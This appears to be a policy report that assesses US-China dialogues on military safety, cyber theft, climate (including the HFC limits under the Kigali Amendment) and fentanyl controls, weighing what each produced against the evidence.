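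A separate working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss additional channels and faster ways to exchange information. China's defence ministry counts this as the group's fourth meeting. In September the two governments had agreed to finish a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention. A Pentagon official had said in July that the department wanted "candid, respectful, clear conversations" with China's military, Stars and Stripes (2026) reported. A clearer procedure could shorten delays, but it would not by itself oblige a Chinese minister to take a call.

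### Why the maritime talks came back

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a paper for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Godek and Elmgren use the maritime talks as a model for talks on AI. They argue that the two governments can sustain a dialogue on shared risks when they meet regularly, keep to a narrow subject and both get practical or strategic value from it.

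The military safety talks have been regular since 2024, but they were irregular for most of their history. The third "annual" meeting took place more than four years after the agreement was signed, and the latest gap lasted from December 2021 to April 2024. Regular meetings seem to be more a sign of good relations than a reason the talks have survived.

The military safety talks stopped in a dispute over a politician's visit to Taiwan, even though they covered only safety at sea and in the air. They resumed three months after the broader defence policy talks. Their narrow subject probably still made them easier to restart, because the same commands could send similar delegations to discuss familiar problems.

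**Practical value** is the most convincing of the three. Both militaries lose people and expensive aircraft in a collision, and neither government wants one to start a fight at a time it didn't choose. But Beijing has also found it useful to withhold the talks, and it could do so in 2022 because it expected Washington to want them back.

Godek and Elmgren's conditions therefore explain why the two governments kept returning to the maritime talks better than how to keep such talks open during a quarrel. After 2022, naval officers on both sides could do little to revive the meetings until the two presidents decided to resume them.

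## The cyber working group and the 2015 cyber agreement

The two governments tried two ways of dealing with American complaints that Chinese hackers were stealing from American companies. A working group of officials met twice in 2013, and China suspended it in May 2014. In September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi promised that neither government would steal trade secrets to help its own companies, and they set up a ministerial dialogue on cybercrime. Detected intrusions by hackers based in China fell sharply in these years, but the decline began more than a year before the promise.

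### The working group of 2013

Secretary of State John Kerry announced the group on 13 April 2013, during a visit to China. Two months earlier Mandiant, an American security company, had published a report that traced years of theft from companies to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. In May the Pentagon for the first time publicly accused the Chinese government and military of hacking American networks.

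Washington's position had weakened by the time the group met. Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), had begun to disclose how widely the agency spied abroad. He told a Hong Kong newspaper that the NSA had hacked computers at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Nextgov's *Why cyber took a back seat in Beijing* (2014) quotes an American policy analyst who expected China to answer any complaint with "Well, stop spying on us."

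The working group first met in Washington on 8 July 2013, two days before that year's S&ED, with both civilian and military officials present. According to the State Department's *U.S.-China Strategic and Economic Dialogue Outcomes of the Strategic Track* (2013), the two sides decided to talk more about rules for how states behave online and to strengthen cooperation between their computer emergency response teams, the specialists who warn of attacks and help to repair the damage. The only deadline was for a second meeting by the end of the year. The Washington Free Beacon, a conservative outlet hostile to the talks, complained, fairly, that the statement on the group "offered no details".

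The officials met again on schedule in the first week of December. Segal, in *Chinese Predictions for Cyberspace in 2014*, found no public account of what they had discussed, and he thought such talks were meant more to reduce mistrust than to produce concrete results. By May 2014 the group had published little beyond plans for further talks. It is unclear whether the emergency teams worked together more closely.

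A more important agreement came from a UN group of experts, where China accepted in June 2013 that existing international law applies to cyberspace, a position it had previously opposed. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., China Meet on Cybersecurity* (2013) reports this among the signs of progress between the two countries, but it happened a month before the working group first met.

### The indictments of May 2014

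On 19 May 2014 the US government charged five officers of Unit 61398 with hacking five companies and a trade union. These were the first US criminal charges against foreign officials for this kind of hacking. The Justice Department's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations* lists 31 counts, covering 2006 to 2014.

Several of the accusations connect the hacking to a commercial dispute or deal. In 2010, an officer allegedly stole pipe specifications from Westinghouse while it was building four nuclear power plants in China and negotiating with a Chinese state-owned company. Another officer allegedly took thousands of files from the solar company SolarWorld, including its cash flow figures and its lawyers' advice on a trade case against Chinese producers. Prosecutors also said the unit had assigned a third officer to do programming for a state-owned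 company, including work on a "secret" database about the iron and steel industries.

No court has tested these claims, because China was never going to hand over its officers for trial. But the charges showed Beijing that American investigators could identify individual hackers and were willing to name them.

The Hindu reported that China suspended the working group barely an hour after the announcement. In *China Reacts Strongly to US Announcement of Indictment Against Chinese Personnel* (2014), a spokesman for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called the charges fabricated and said that Chinese officials and soldiers had "never engaged or participated in cyber theft of trade secrets". He accused the United States of large-scale spying on Chinese companies, universities and government departments, and of a "lack of sincerity" about solving the problem through talks.

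The dispute that halted the cyber group was about hacking, the group's own subject, and Chinese officials would have found it awkward to discuss that with a government that had just charged their colleagues. By contrast, when China broke off military talks over Taiwan, it was punishing Washington for something the talks did not cover. The cyber group does not seem to have met again. Some contact resumed later in 2014, when China's top internet regulator and an American under secretary of state attended an internet industry forum in Washington, according to USC's *China, US re-connect on cyber talk*. The forum could bring officials together, but it could not replace a meeting between the two militaries.

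### What the two presidents promised

Washington next threatened sanctions. On 1 April 2015 Obama signed an order that let the Treasury freeze the American assets of anyone responsible for serious hacking, including large thefts of trade secrets for commercial gain. The order also barred such people from entering the United States. By the end of August newspapers were reporting that officials had begun preparing sanctions against Chinese companies and individuals.

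On 16 September, about a week before Xi arrived, Obama called the theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop". *U.S.–China Cyber Agreement* (Rollins, Lawrence and colleagues, 2015), a briefing for Congress, also mentions press reports that China had arrested a handful of hackers at Washington's urging before the visit. By mid-October, the Treasury had not used the order against anyone.

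The presidents announced their agreement on 25 September. According to the White House's *President Xi Jinping’s State Visit to the United States* (2015), neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets and other confidential business information. The promise applied only to theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors".

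This wording left out several kinds of theft. It did not cover a criminal gang that stole a design without the government's knowledge, or an employee who carried documents out of the building. The largest omission was espionage for the state. A Chinese government hacker could still steal the plans of an American fighter aircraft to help China's air force defend against it, but stealing the plans of an airliner so that a Chinese manufacturer could copy it would break China's promise.

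The most notorious hacking case of that summer therefore fell outside the agreement. The US government had disclosed that intruders had taken records on more than 21 million people from its personnel office. Such records are useful to a spy agency but have little commercial value. American officials attributed the theft to China.

The United States did not want the agreement to cover state espionage because it spied on China and intended to continue. For years, US officials had tried to persuade Beijing that spying for national security was normal but spying for companies was not. Rollins and colleagues thought China appeared to have accepted this distinction for the first time.

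The *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, contains the same promise word for word. A broader passage in its section on technology and trade covers theft by any method and says companies should not profit from illegally acquired technology. That passage is weaker than the promise because it only affirms what states and companies "should not" do.

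It is unclear how much China conceded. Xi endorsed the promise in person, which gave Chinese officials a clear public statement of policy. But his government had always denied stealing trade secrets, so it could promise not to steal them without admitting that anything had to change. The later promise in Phase One not to force companies to hand over technology had the same weakness. Some observers also doubted that the agreement reflected the intentions of the Chinese army, some of whose officers the United States had charged.

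The two governments created a ministerial dialogue to handle requests for help with cybercrime. The US attorney general and secretary of homeland security led the American side, and China was to appoint an official of ministerial rank. The dialogue would review how quickly and well each side answered the other's requests, and a hotline would let officials raise problems with those requests at a higher level. The first meeting was due by the end of 2015, with two a year after that. The two sides kept to this schedule under Obama, meeting in December 2015, June 2016 and December 2016.

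A separate group of senior experts would discuss rules for state behaviour. According to China Daily's *China, US talk cyber standards* (2016), it met in Washington in May 2016, with foreign ministry, defence and other officials from both sides, and expected to meet twice a year. It took over part of the suspended working group's subject, but it is unclear whether it met again.

### FireEye's count of intrusions

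The best public evidence on whether China kept its promise comes from FireEye, the American security company that had bought Mandiant. *Redline Drawn* (2016) reviewed three and a half years of activity by 72 groups that FireEye believed worked in China or for Chinese state interests, using evidence from the company's investigations of break-ins, its monitoring service for customers and its detection software. It counted an intrusion only when someone outside a victim's network had succeeded in entering it.

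The analysts found 262 such intrusions, 182 of them in the United States and 80 in 25 other countries and territories. The number began to fall in mid-2014. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) put the drop at 90 percent over two years. The number fell fastest in the summer of 2015, just before Xi's visit, according to NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US*. FireEye thought Beijing might have arranged this sharper drop to avoid embarrassment during the visit, but the number was already falling by then.

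Intrusions continued after the agreement. Between September 2015 and June 2016, FireEye saw 13 groups break into the networks of companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. In April and May 2016, three groups entered the networks of four firms involved in making semiconductors, though FireEye did not see them take any data. Another group, which had broken into an American technology company before the agreement, kept collecting files about navigation software there until March 2016.

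FireEye's figures have several weaknesses. The company sees mainly its own customers' networks, and it did not say which industries saw the greatest fall. The national security blog emptywheel pointed out that victims often call in investigators months or years after a break-in, so the counts for recent months could still rise. This delay may have exaggerated the fall in early 2016. It is less likely to explain the fall that began in 2014, because victims had already had about two years to discover intrusions from that time.

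The monthly chart also counts active intrusions, so one that lasts a year is presumably counted 12 times. If companies had become better at finding and removing intruders, the count would have fallen even if hackers were breaking in just as often. Still, a drop of around 90 percent is probably too large for these problems to explain fully.

### Why the intrusions fell

Supporters of the agreement had some reason to claim success. Scott Harold, an American analyst, told VOA (2016) that security companies had seen Chinese groups change their behaviour and targets, though "not in every case", and concluded that the agreement had real consequences. But the decline began in mid-2014, before the agreement was made in September 2015, so the agreement could at most have deepened or prolonged it.

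The indictments fit the timing much better, since the United States announced them in May 2014, around when the decline began. The sanctions threat fits the second, steeper drop in the summer of 2015. FireEye describes one group that attacked several American victims through 2014 and then stopped, but went on to attack organisations in Taiwan, India and Japan. This would make sense if its leaders feared American punishment in particular, but the group is only one of 72.

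Kevin Mandia, who founded Mandiant and had just become FireEye's chief executive, attributed part of the decline to embarrassment over Mandiant's 2013 report. He had an interest in that explanation, and the decline came more than a year after the report. The report probably mattered more by giving American officials the public support to bring charges.

Changes inside China could also explain the decline. When it began, Xi was already campaigning against corruption, including by officials and officers who used state resources for their own purposes. That would have included military hackers who sold stolen designs to companies on the side. Xi also took personal charge of internet security policy in February 2014. The main reorganisation of the military's hacking units, which put them in a new branch called the Strategic Support Force, came only on 31 December 2015, after the decline had begun.

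This explanation has an advantage over American pressure because FireEye found an overall decline across the United States and 25 other countries and territories. Italy and Japan, for example, had not charged any Chinese officers or threatened sanctions. A government that tightened control over its hackers would probably reduce unauthorised attacks everywhere. But FireEye did not publish separate trends for each country, so it is hard to know how similar the decline was outside the United States.

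The hackers may have become better at hiding, as Fortune's *Data Sheet* (2016) suggested. FireEye could not rule this out because it could count only what it detected. Its analysts saw one group replace many of its tools after another report exposed them. But they found no coordinated change across the groups, and one group had used the same tools against chemical companies for two years. Better concealment probably explains only a small part of the fall, since dozens of groups would have had to improve at roughly the same time to produce most of it.

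American pressure and Xi's campaign for control together explain the evidence best. The agreement's effect is hard to separate from the effect of the pressure, because Beijing made its promise while Washington was preparing sanctions. The agreement may have given Xi a respectable way to do what the threat of sanctions was already pushing him to do. FireEye treated the agreement as one event in a change that had been under way for years.

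### Later accusations and the problem of intent

The US government later concluded that China had broken its promise. In 2018, in the investigation that led to the tariffs, it accused China of continuing to steal trade secrets. That December prosecutors charged two Chinese hackers, whom they linked to China's Ministry of State Security, over a campaign that ran from 2006 to 2018 and reached dozens of technology companies. Rod Rosenstein, the deputy attorney general, said the hacking violated China's commitment. China's foreign ministry denied the accusation, as it had in 2014.

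The ministry the prosecutors named took part in the 2015 cybercrime dialogue. The 2014 charges were against army officers, so the later case also fits a suspicion that China moved some of its commercial spying from the army to civilian intelligence instead of ending it, though two criminal cases are not enough to establish that.

The 2018 charges were conspiracy to hack computers, conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and identity theft. None of them required prosecutors to show that the hackers wanted to help Chinese companies. To show that China had broken the promise of 2015, an accuser would have to establish each of these points:

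1. Someone broke into the network and took confidential business information.
2. The intruder worked for the Chinese government, or the government knowingly supported the theft.
3. The purpose was to give companies a commercial advantage.

Investigators can often tell from traces in the victim's network that a theft took place. Identifying the intruder is harder. FireEye's analysts combined clues such as the tools used, the hours worked and the language settings in the software. Even when they were confident that a group was Chinese, they often could not tell how much the state directed it. Its members might have been soldiers, contractors, patriotic volunteers or criminals.

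The last point usually depends on evidence outside the victim's network. Navigation software can guide an airliner or a missile, and the intruder copies the same files in either case. FireEye noted that an investigator would need to see what happened to the data afterwards. Even that might not settle the question if a state-owned company makes both civilian and military aircraft. Evidence like the database described in the 2014 indictment could settle it, because that database linked a hacking unit directly to a company. A government that has such evidence often cannot publish it without revealing how its spies got it.

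China could not easily prove its innocence either, because it would have to open its intelligence agencies' files to the Americans, which no government would do. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, wrote in September 2026 that the agreement had been "short-lived and unenforceable", partly because neither side trusts the other to judge intent.

At unofficial talks in Beijing in January 2017, some Chinese participants showed interest in a neutral body that would decide who was behind an attack. That body might have helped identify intruders but could have done little to establish their motives. A ban on entering certain kinds of network, whatever the reason, would have removed the question of intent, but Washington was unlikely to accept one because it would have restricted American spying too. The clause on intent made the promise hard to verify, but it also allowed both governments to sign.

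### What became of the hotline

The agreement's best-documented result is a channel for exchanging reports of ordinary cybercrime. The two sides took almost nine months to set up an email address for it, and some observers mocked them when they announced it in June 2016. By January 2017, Chinese participants in the unofficial talks said that officials had used it to handle more than 2,000 incidents. Adam Segal, who attended the talks, reports this in *The Continued Importance of the U.S.-China Cyber Dialogue* (2017), published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

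Most of the incidents involved fake websites, website security flaws and botnets (networks of hijacked computers). Both governments wanted to stop such crimes and could help without admitting to anything. The figure comes only from the Chinese side and covers cases handled, not cases solved. The channel was still more useful than its critics had expected, although it did not deal with the trade secret thefts that had led to the agreement.

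In 2017 the Trump administration moved the ministers' work into the law enforcement and cyber security branch of the Comprehensive Dialogue. That branch met only once, in October 2017, and the two sides promised to keep using the hotline. The ministerial talks then lapsed. Counting the October meeting, there had been four in less than two years.

It is unclear whether anyone still answers the email address, or whether the two governments have another working channel for cybercrime in 2026. The military telephone lines could carry a warning about a dangerous cyber attack, but they connect defence officials, who would not normally handle cases such as a fake website or a stolen design.

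## The climate working groups, 2013–2024

On 13 April 2013, the day Kerry announced the cyber group, the two governments agreed to set up a Climate Change Working Group. It ran for almost four years and lapsed when the first Trump administration took office. In 2021 the governments promised a successor, but China suspended climate talks in August 2022 before the new group had met. It held two meetings in 2024 and does not seem to have met since. The best-documented result of the climate talks is China's binding limit on a family of refrigerant gases, a step Beijing had resisted until 2013.

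### What the first group did

Xie Zhenhua, a vice chairman of China's main planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), chaired the group with Todd Stern, the American climate envoy. It reported to the S&ED every summer and met once more between rounds. Its five original initiatives aimed to cut greenhouse gases and air pollution, according to the U.S. State Department's *U.S.-China Climate Change Working Group Fact Sheet* (2013). They covered heavy vehicles, smart grids, carbon capture, emissions data, and energy use in buildings and industry. *U.S. and China Agree on Concrete Action Steps*, from the American environmental group NRDC, notes that the February 2014 plans gave each task a lead agency and a deadline. Officials later added forests, industrial boilers, low-carbon cities and, in 2016, ports and ships.

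In June 2015 the two sides announced over 50 results on climate and clean energy, some of them from the working group, according to the U.S. State Department's *United States and China Strengthen Climate Change Cooperation* (2015).

The vehicle initiative led to the clearest changes in regulation. In the July 2014 report of the U.S.-China Climate Change Working Group (2014), the United States promised to finish new greenhouse gas standards for trucks by the end of 2016, and it did so in August 2016. China promised to sell only low-sulphur petrol and diesel nationwide by the end of 2017, because the strictest exhaust standards depend on clean fuel, and to finish those standards, known as China VI, by about the same date. It required the cleaner fuel from January 2017, a year early. It published the China VI standard for cars in December 2016, also early, and the one for trucks in June 2018,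 about six months late.

All of these count as deliveries. The United States contributed to the Chinese rules, though how much is harder to measure. US officials ran workshops and a study tour, and the two environment agencies planned to test the same engine in both countries to compare their methods. Earlier Chinese standards mostly followed European ones, but the new standard for cars also borrowed American rules on petrol vapour and on-board diagnostics.

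The smart grid initiative mainly produced measurements. Engineers compared results from four demonstration sites, two in each country. According to the U.S. State Department's *U.S.-China Strategic & Economic Dialogue Outcomes of the Strategic Track* (2016), a joint paper estimated that the benefits of the main technologies were three to seven times their cost. That estimate is about the equipment, and it was made by people promoting the projects. The project in Irvine, California, was under way before the group existed, so the talks helped the two sides compare results more than they helped build anything.

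American experts also helped the NDRC design a system for reporting industrial emissions, which a carbon market needs. China had promised that a national market would start in 2017. It announced the market that December, but trading began only in July 2021.

In November 2014, Obama and Xi jointly announced their climate targets for the following decade. The presidents settled the targets themselves, and the group's main contribution was to help prepare for the announcement. Officials had agreed in February to share their plans for the period after 2020, and they met four times in the year before the July report.

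### From Sunnylands to Kigali

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) are gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. Manufacturers adopted them because the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, was phasing out older refrigerants. HFCs do not deplete the ozone layer, but many trap heat far more powerfully than carbon dioxide. From 2009 the United States, Canada and Mexico proposed an amendment every year to bring HFCs under the treaty, and China, India and Brazil opposed it.

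| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| June 2013 | Obama and Xi agree at Sunnylands, California, to use the Montreal Protocol to reduce HFCs |
| September 2013 | They agree on a contact group under the protocol, which may discuss an amendment |
| November 2015 | The protocol's members agree in Dubai to work towards an amendment in 2016 |
| June and September 2016 | The two governments promise to work for an amendment that year |
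| October 2016 | The members adopt the amendment in Kigali, Rwanda |
| June 2021 | China accepts the amendment, which takes effect for it in September |
| 2024 | China must hold its production and use of HFCs at or below a baseline |
| 2029 to 2045 | China's limit falls in steps from 90 to 20 percent of the baseline |

The first step was a vague agreement. According to the White House's *United States and China Agree to Work Together on Phase Down* (2013), the two presidents agreed to use "the expertise and institutions of the Montreal Protocol" to reduce HFCs. They set no date or amount and did not mention amending the protocol. But China had until then insisted that HFCs belonged in the UN climate talks, and the agreement opened the way to negotiations under the protocol, where countries could adopt a binding rule.

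*China's Shifting Stance on Hydrofluorocarbons* (Hart 2013), published by the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, gives the best account of why China changed its position on HFCs. China's state-owned chemical companies had invested heavily in HFC plants that they could not convert to other products. One of them, Sinochem Lantian, had raised its profits from HFCs and similar substitutes by 48 percent in a year. The environment ministry, which handled the Montreal Protocol, was too weak to overrule these companies. The NDRC was strong enough, but it handled the climate treaty and did not want to make concessions in a forum that another agency led.

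Two things changed that. Countries that imported Chinese air conditioners were considering their own restrictions, so the manufacturers had reason to prefer one international timetable. The Chinese cabinet had also told the NDRC to control HFCs under the five-year plan that began in 2011. The Sunnylands text then kept HFCs within the climate treaty for reporting, which Hart considers the only way to get the NDRC's agreement. Xie probably also helped, since he had overseen China's Montreal Protocol work as environment minister before joining the NDRC.

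Hart credits both American pressure and the NDRC. She wrote within days of the summit and wanted more American leadership on climate, but her explanation fits the wording of the agreement well. It also shows that part of the Chinese government already wanted what Washington was asking for. The amendment also needed the agreement of many other governments. India and several Gulf states held out for a later timetable, while European, African and island countries pressed for a faster one.

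China took nearly five years to accept the amendment. Xi announced the decision in April 2021 on a video call with the leaders of France and Germany, the same week Kerry was in Shanghai for climate talks. The United States ratified the amendment in October 2022, more than a year after China.

### What the HFC limits have changed so far

Chinese officials are applying the limits. Dahe.cn (2025) reports that the national plan includes the 10 percent cut due by 2029. CHEAA, a Chinese appliance industry site, reports that the environment ministry has set production and import quotas for 2026.

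However, the limits have not yet required much of China. *China's emissions of climate-harming refrigerants now more than a fifth*, from the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency, puts China's HFC use in 2023 at only 85 percent of the baseline. China could therefore increase its use by almost 18 percent and still comply, and even the 2029 limit is about 6 percent above the 2023 level. *China's HFC emissions account for more than 20% of global emissions*, from the International Institute of Refrigeration, reports that Chinese emissions of three of the main HFCs rose from the equivalent of 7.1 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2005 to 206.4 million in 2022. The benefit should come later. A modelling study summarised by the same institute put it at 18.9 billion tonnes by 2060 if China keeps to the timetable.

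The record on one gas, HFC-23, is worse. It is a by-product of making HCFC-22, an older refrigerant of which China is the largest producer. In 2015, China and India began programmes to destroy the gas. Stanley, Say and colleagues (2020), in *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions*, calculated that these programmes should have cut world emissions by 87 percent between 2014 and 2017, but the team's air measurements showed an increase.

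China banned direct emissions of HFC-23 from these factories in September 2021, according to IGSD's *China Takes Steps to Address HFC-23 Emissions*. By 2023, world emissions had fallen about a fifth from their 2019 peak, but they were still far above what governments reported. UNEP (2026), a scientific assessment for the Montreal Protocol, puts 2023 emissions at 14,200 tonnes based on atmospheric measurements, compared with an estimated 1,600 to 3,700 tonnes from all known sources. Chemical reactions in the atmosphere explain only a small part of the difference.

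The gap is global, so it does not show how much Chinese factories emitted. But *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* also estimates emissions from eastern China separately and finds them substantially higher than reported. China issued the rule it had promised, but some of its factories have probably not been following it. Scientists could discover this without China's permission because the gas drifts across borders. Outsiders had no similar way to check for stolen trade secrets or forced technology transfer.

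### The lapse of 2017 and the link with California

In September 2016 both countries joined the Paris climate agreement on the same day. They also planned a summit of mayors and governors in Boston for 2017, according to the White House's *U.S.-China Climate Change Cooperation Outcomes* (2016), and the working group expected to meet in China early that year. Neither meeting seems to have taken place. The Comprehensive Dialogue that replaced the S&ED had no branch for climate, and on 1 June 2017 Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris agreement.

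California kept some of the contact with China going. Five days after Trump's announcement, Governor Jerry Brown met Xi in Beijing, and the state signed a clean technology agreement with China's science ministry. In 2019 Brown helped found the California-China Climate Institute, which works with Tsinghua University in Beijing. California had practical policies to discuss because it sets its own car standards and runs its own carbon market. But a state cannot sign a treaty or commit the whole country to climate targets.

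The connection was still useful when the two governments wanted to talk again. Li's *Analysis on U.S.-China Sunnylands Statement* lists Governor Gavin Newsom's October 2023 trip to China among the contacts that led to that year's agreement.

### The group promised at Glasgow

Kerry returned to government in 2021 as Biden's climate envoy, and Xie was again his counterpart. At the UN climate conference in Glasgow that November, they promised a working group on climate action in the 2020s. Climate talks resumed after Biden and Xi met in Bali in November 2022. Kerry visited Beijing in July 2023, and he and Xie completed a joint statement at Sunnylands in early November.

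*China, US to put climate working group into operation* (Hou, 2023) reports that the statement activated the group two years after it was promised. China's State Council dates the group's launch to January 2024. Around then, John Podesta replaced Kerry and Liu Zhenmin replaced Xie.

The group met in Washington on 8 and 9 May 2024 and in Beijing from 4 to 6 September. The first meeting covered energy, methane, recycling, deforestation and local government, according to Tsinghua University's *Readout on Meeting of the U.S.-China Working Group on Enhancing Climate Action*. Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold meeting on enhancing climate action* (2024) reported that officials also discussed their next national targets at the second. The public accounts mostly describe exchanges of views, so the promises of November 2023 are a better test of the group than its meetings.

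### The Sunnylands promises

In *The new U.S.-China climate statement*, Hultman, Cui and colleagues wrote that the statement contained "substantial new areas of commitment." Four of its promises can be compared with what has happened since.

**Targets for all greenhouse gases.** Each government promised that its 2035 target would cover the whole economy and every greenhouse gas. China's earlier targets had covered mainly carbon dioxide. Both governments kept the promise. In December 2024 the Biden administration set a target of 61 to 66 percent below the 2005 level, and in September 2025 Xi announced that China would cut its net greenhouse gas emissions by 7 to 10 percent from their peak. China's target was much weaker than many climate analysts had hoped, and because Beijing did not say how high the peak would be, nobody could calculate the permitted emissions in tonnes.

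**Methane.** The United States and China each delivered part of what they promised on methane. Both had agreed to carry out their national methane plans and to set up a technical group to develop methane measures or targets for 2035, according to the IEA's *Sunnylands Statement on Enhancing Cooperation to Address the Climate Crisis* (2024). The American target of December 2024 included a cut in methane of at least 35 percent from 2005. China's target had no separate figure for methane, and neither did its national plan of November 2023. But China did tighten its standard in 2024 for gas from coal mines, one of its largest sources of methane. In 2025 the US Congress cancelled the rule for charging oil and gas companies for excess methane.

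**Other gases.** The two governments promised only to cooperate on measures to manage nitrous oxide, which comes largely from fertiliser and chemical plants. That promise is too vague to verify. They also promised to work together on HFCs under the Kigali Amendment, which already bound both of them.

Each country promised to "advance" at least five large cooperative carbon capture projects by 2030, according to S&P Global's *US, China to collaborate on large-scale CCUS projects* (2023). There is no public sign that the two governments have since agreed on a list of five projects each. It is too early to call the promise broken, but its wording is weak, because a government could claim to have advanced a project by paying for a design. The first working group's experience was not encouraging. By 2016 it had matched Chinese and American companies and universities in six pairs, but the leading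 achievements it could name were one company's announced plan to store a million tonnes a year and an unfinished engineering design.

### Official contact since January 2025

Trump ordered a second withdrawal from the Paris agreement on his first day back in office, and it took effect in January 2026. His administration closed the State Department office that handled climate negotiations and sent no senior officials to the UN climate conference in Brazil in November 2025. The working group does not seem to have met since he returned, but neither government appears to have announced its end, so it is best described as having lapsed again.

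The Chinese hosts may have expected this. They also held a round table for local governments during the September 2024 meeting in Beijing. China Policy's *PRC holds climate meeting with US at both national and sub-national level* describes the round table as a possible safeguard against a Trump victory. Podesta, Liu and the US ambassador attended, according to the Center for Global Sustainability at the University of Maryland. Contacts between states, provinces and universities do not need Washington's approval in the same way, though they could not have produced any of the four Sunnylands promises.

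### Chinese motives and the effect of talks

China had strong reasons of its own to act on climate. Severe smog in Beijing in January 2013 had made air quality a political problem before the first working group existed, and cleaner fuel and exhaust standards were an obvious response. Chinese companies also came to dominate solar panel and battery manufacturing, so the shift to clean energy brought them sales at home and abroad.

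China continued to act on climate when the talks were not running, which is the best evidence that these motives were enough to produce much of what it did. It kept expanding wind and solar power after 2017. In September 2020, when there was no official climate dialogue with Washington, Xi promised carbon neutrality by 2060, and he announced the 2035 target eight months after Trump's return. US policy reversed whenever the presidency changed party, which also suggests that domestic politics mattered more than the talks.

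The HFC agreement is the best evidence that the talks did change China's position. China had blocked an amendment for four years and its chemical companies stood to lose money, yet it changed its position in a text negotiated with the United States. The NDRC might eventually have forced the change, but American pressure and the Sunnylands wording probably made it happen sooner. The promise to cover all greenhouse gases is weaker evidence, because China would have faced the same request a few weeks later, when the UN climate conference encouraged every country to do this.

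Methane is a harder test, because capturing gas from coal mines often costs more than the gas is worth and does little for urban smog. China promised a national plan at Glasgow in 2021 and published it on the last day of Kerry and Xie's talks at Sunnylands. The timing suggests the talks influenced when the plan appeared, but they did not persuade Beijing to include a target for total methane emissions.

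## Cooperation on fentanyl, 2018–2026

In December 2018 Xi promised Trump that China would tighten its controls on fentanyl, a synthetic painkiller about 100 times as potent as morphine. Illegal fentanyl was killing tens of thousands of Americans a year. China kept the promise within five months, and direct shipments from China almost stopped. But Mexican cartels made fentanyl from Chinese chemicals instead, and American deaths kept rising until 2023. China halted all drug cooperation in August 2022 and resumed it in November 2023. Since then the two governments have dealt with the chemicals through a working group, which first met in January 2024, and through a bargain over tariffs.

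### How governments control a drug and its ingredients

A Chinese company can supply the fentanyl trade with the finished drug, with precursors (the chemicals that a laboratory turns into fentanyl), or with pre-precursors (the chemicals used to make precursors). The further back a chemical is in this chain, the more likely it is to have lawful uses. In testimony to Congress, *China's Role in America's Fentanyl Crisis*, Liu (2026) points out that the industry that supplies traffickers also supplies makers of medicines, pesticides and plastics. Strict controls on a pre-precursor therefore burden honest companies, and a dishonest seller can claim not to know what the buyer wanted the chemical for.

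Governments control such substances by scheduling them, which means adding them to a legal list. Making or selling a scheduled drug without permission is a crime. The rules for scheduled chemicals vary. In China, a company needs a provincial government's approval to make or sell the two closest precursors of fentanyl. For three other precursors, the company only has to report its production and sales within 30 days, but the buyer needs approval from the local police.

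Scheduling drugs one at a time works badly for fentanyl because a chemist can alter the molecule slightly and get a similar drug that is not on the list. By September 2018 China had listed 25 fentanyl-related substances individually. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026), laboratories could make thousands of such substances.

Controlling a whole class of drugs solves this problem because the legal definition describes a chemical structure instead of naming each drug. China's definition specifies four kinds of change to the fentanyl molecule and covers any substance with one or more of them, even if nobody has made it yet. Precursors are harder to define this way because chemists can make the same drug from many different starting materials.

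### The promise of 2018

After the presidents met in Buenos Aires, the White House said, imprecisely, that Xi had agreed to make fentanyl a controlled substance. China already controlled fentanyl itself, but it then extended its controls to the whole class of fentanyl-related substances. It announced the rule on 1 April 2019 and brought it into force on 1 May. China was the first country to control the whole class, according to *Controlling Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025), a white paper from its State Council Information Office.

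The best-documented result of the drug cooperation is the drop in fentanyl that American officials found coming directly from China. In 2016 and 2017, China was the source of 97 percent of the high-purity fentanyl they seized from shipments to the United States. In March 2025, the State Department reported that officials had found almost none coming directly from China since the 2019 rule.

The American request probably mattered a good deal. The white paper calls the rule a proactive step for the good of humanity but also says fentanyl had done only limited harm in China. Beijing therefore had less reason of its own to act on fentanyl than on smog or patents.

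The effect on American deaths was much smaller. *US-China fentanyl cooperation yields benefits* (Nepal News, 2025) reports a Peterson Institute finding that the rule was associated with about 25 percent fewer overdose deaths for a limited period. But deaths from synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl, rose from about 36,000 in 2019 to a peak of 77,695 in the year to June 2023.

The cartels had taken over production and needed only the ingredients from China. American negotiators had asked China to control fentanyl itself, and China did. They could have asked for controls on precursors too, but China had already scheduled the two closest ones in 2017, and traffickers had responded by switching to others, so any list agreed in 2018 would soon have been out of date.

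Beijing's reading of its own law made this worse. For years Chinese officials said they could not act against companies that sold unscheduled chemicals. They had a point, since police in most countries cannot easily punish someone for selling a legal product. But Brookings' *China and synthetic drugs* describes Chinese sellers who advertised such chemicals in Spanish and promised to "clear customs in Mexico". These sellers very likely knew something about their buyers.

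### Woodside and the working group

China agreed to resume cooperation when Biden and Xi met at Woodside in November 2023. In return, the US Commerce Department removed the Chinese Ministry of Public Security's Institute of Forensic Science from a trade blacklist that restricted its access to American technology. Washington had blacklisted the institute in 2020 over alleged abuses against Uyghurs and other minorities in Xinjiang. The removal had little effect on US trade, but the United States gave up a human rights penalty to get help with drugs.

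Within days, China's narcotics commission warned companies and individuals against selling chemicals that could end up in illegal drugs. Liu treats the notice as a signal to the industry rather than evidence of enforcement.

The counternarcotics working group held its first meeting in Beijing on 30 January 2024 and a meeting of senior officials in the United States on 31 July. China says the two sides exchanged information more than 100 times between the start of 2024 and March 2025, but American accounts contain too little detail to confirm what the exchanges achieved. It is unclear whether the group has met since Trump returned to office, though the police and drug agencies have continued to meet.

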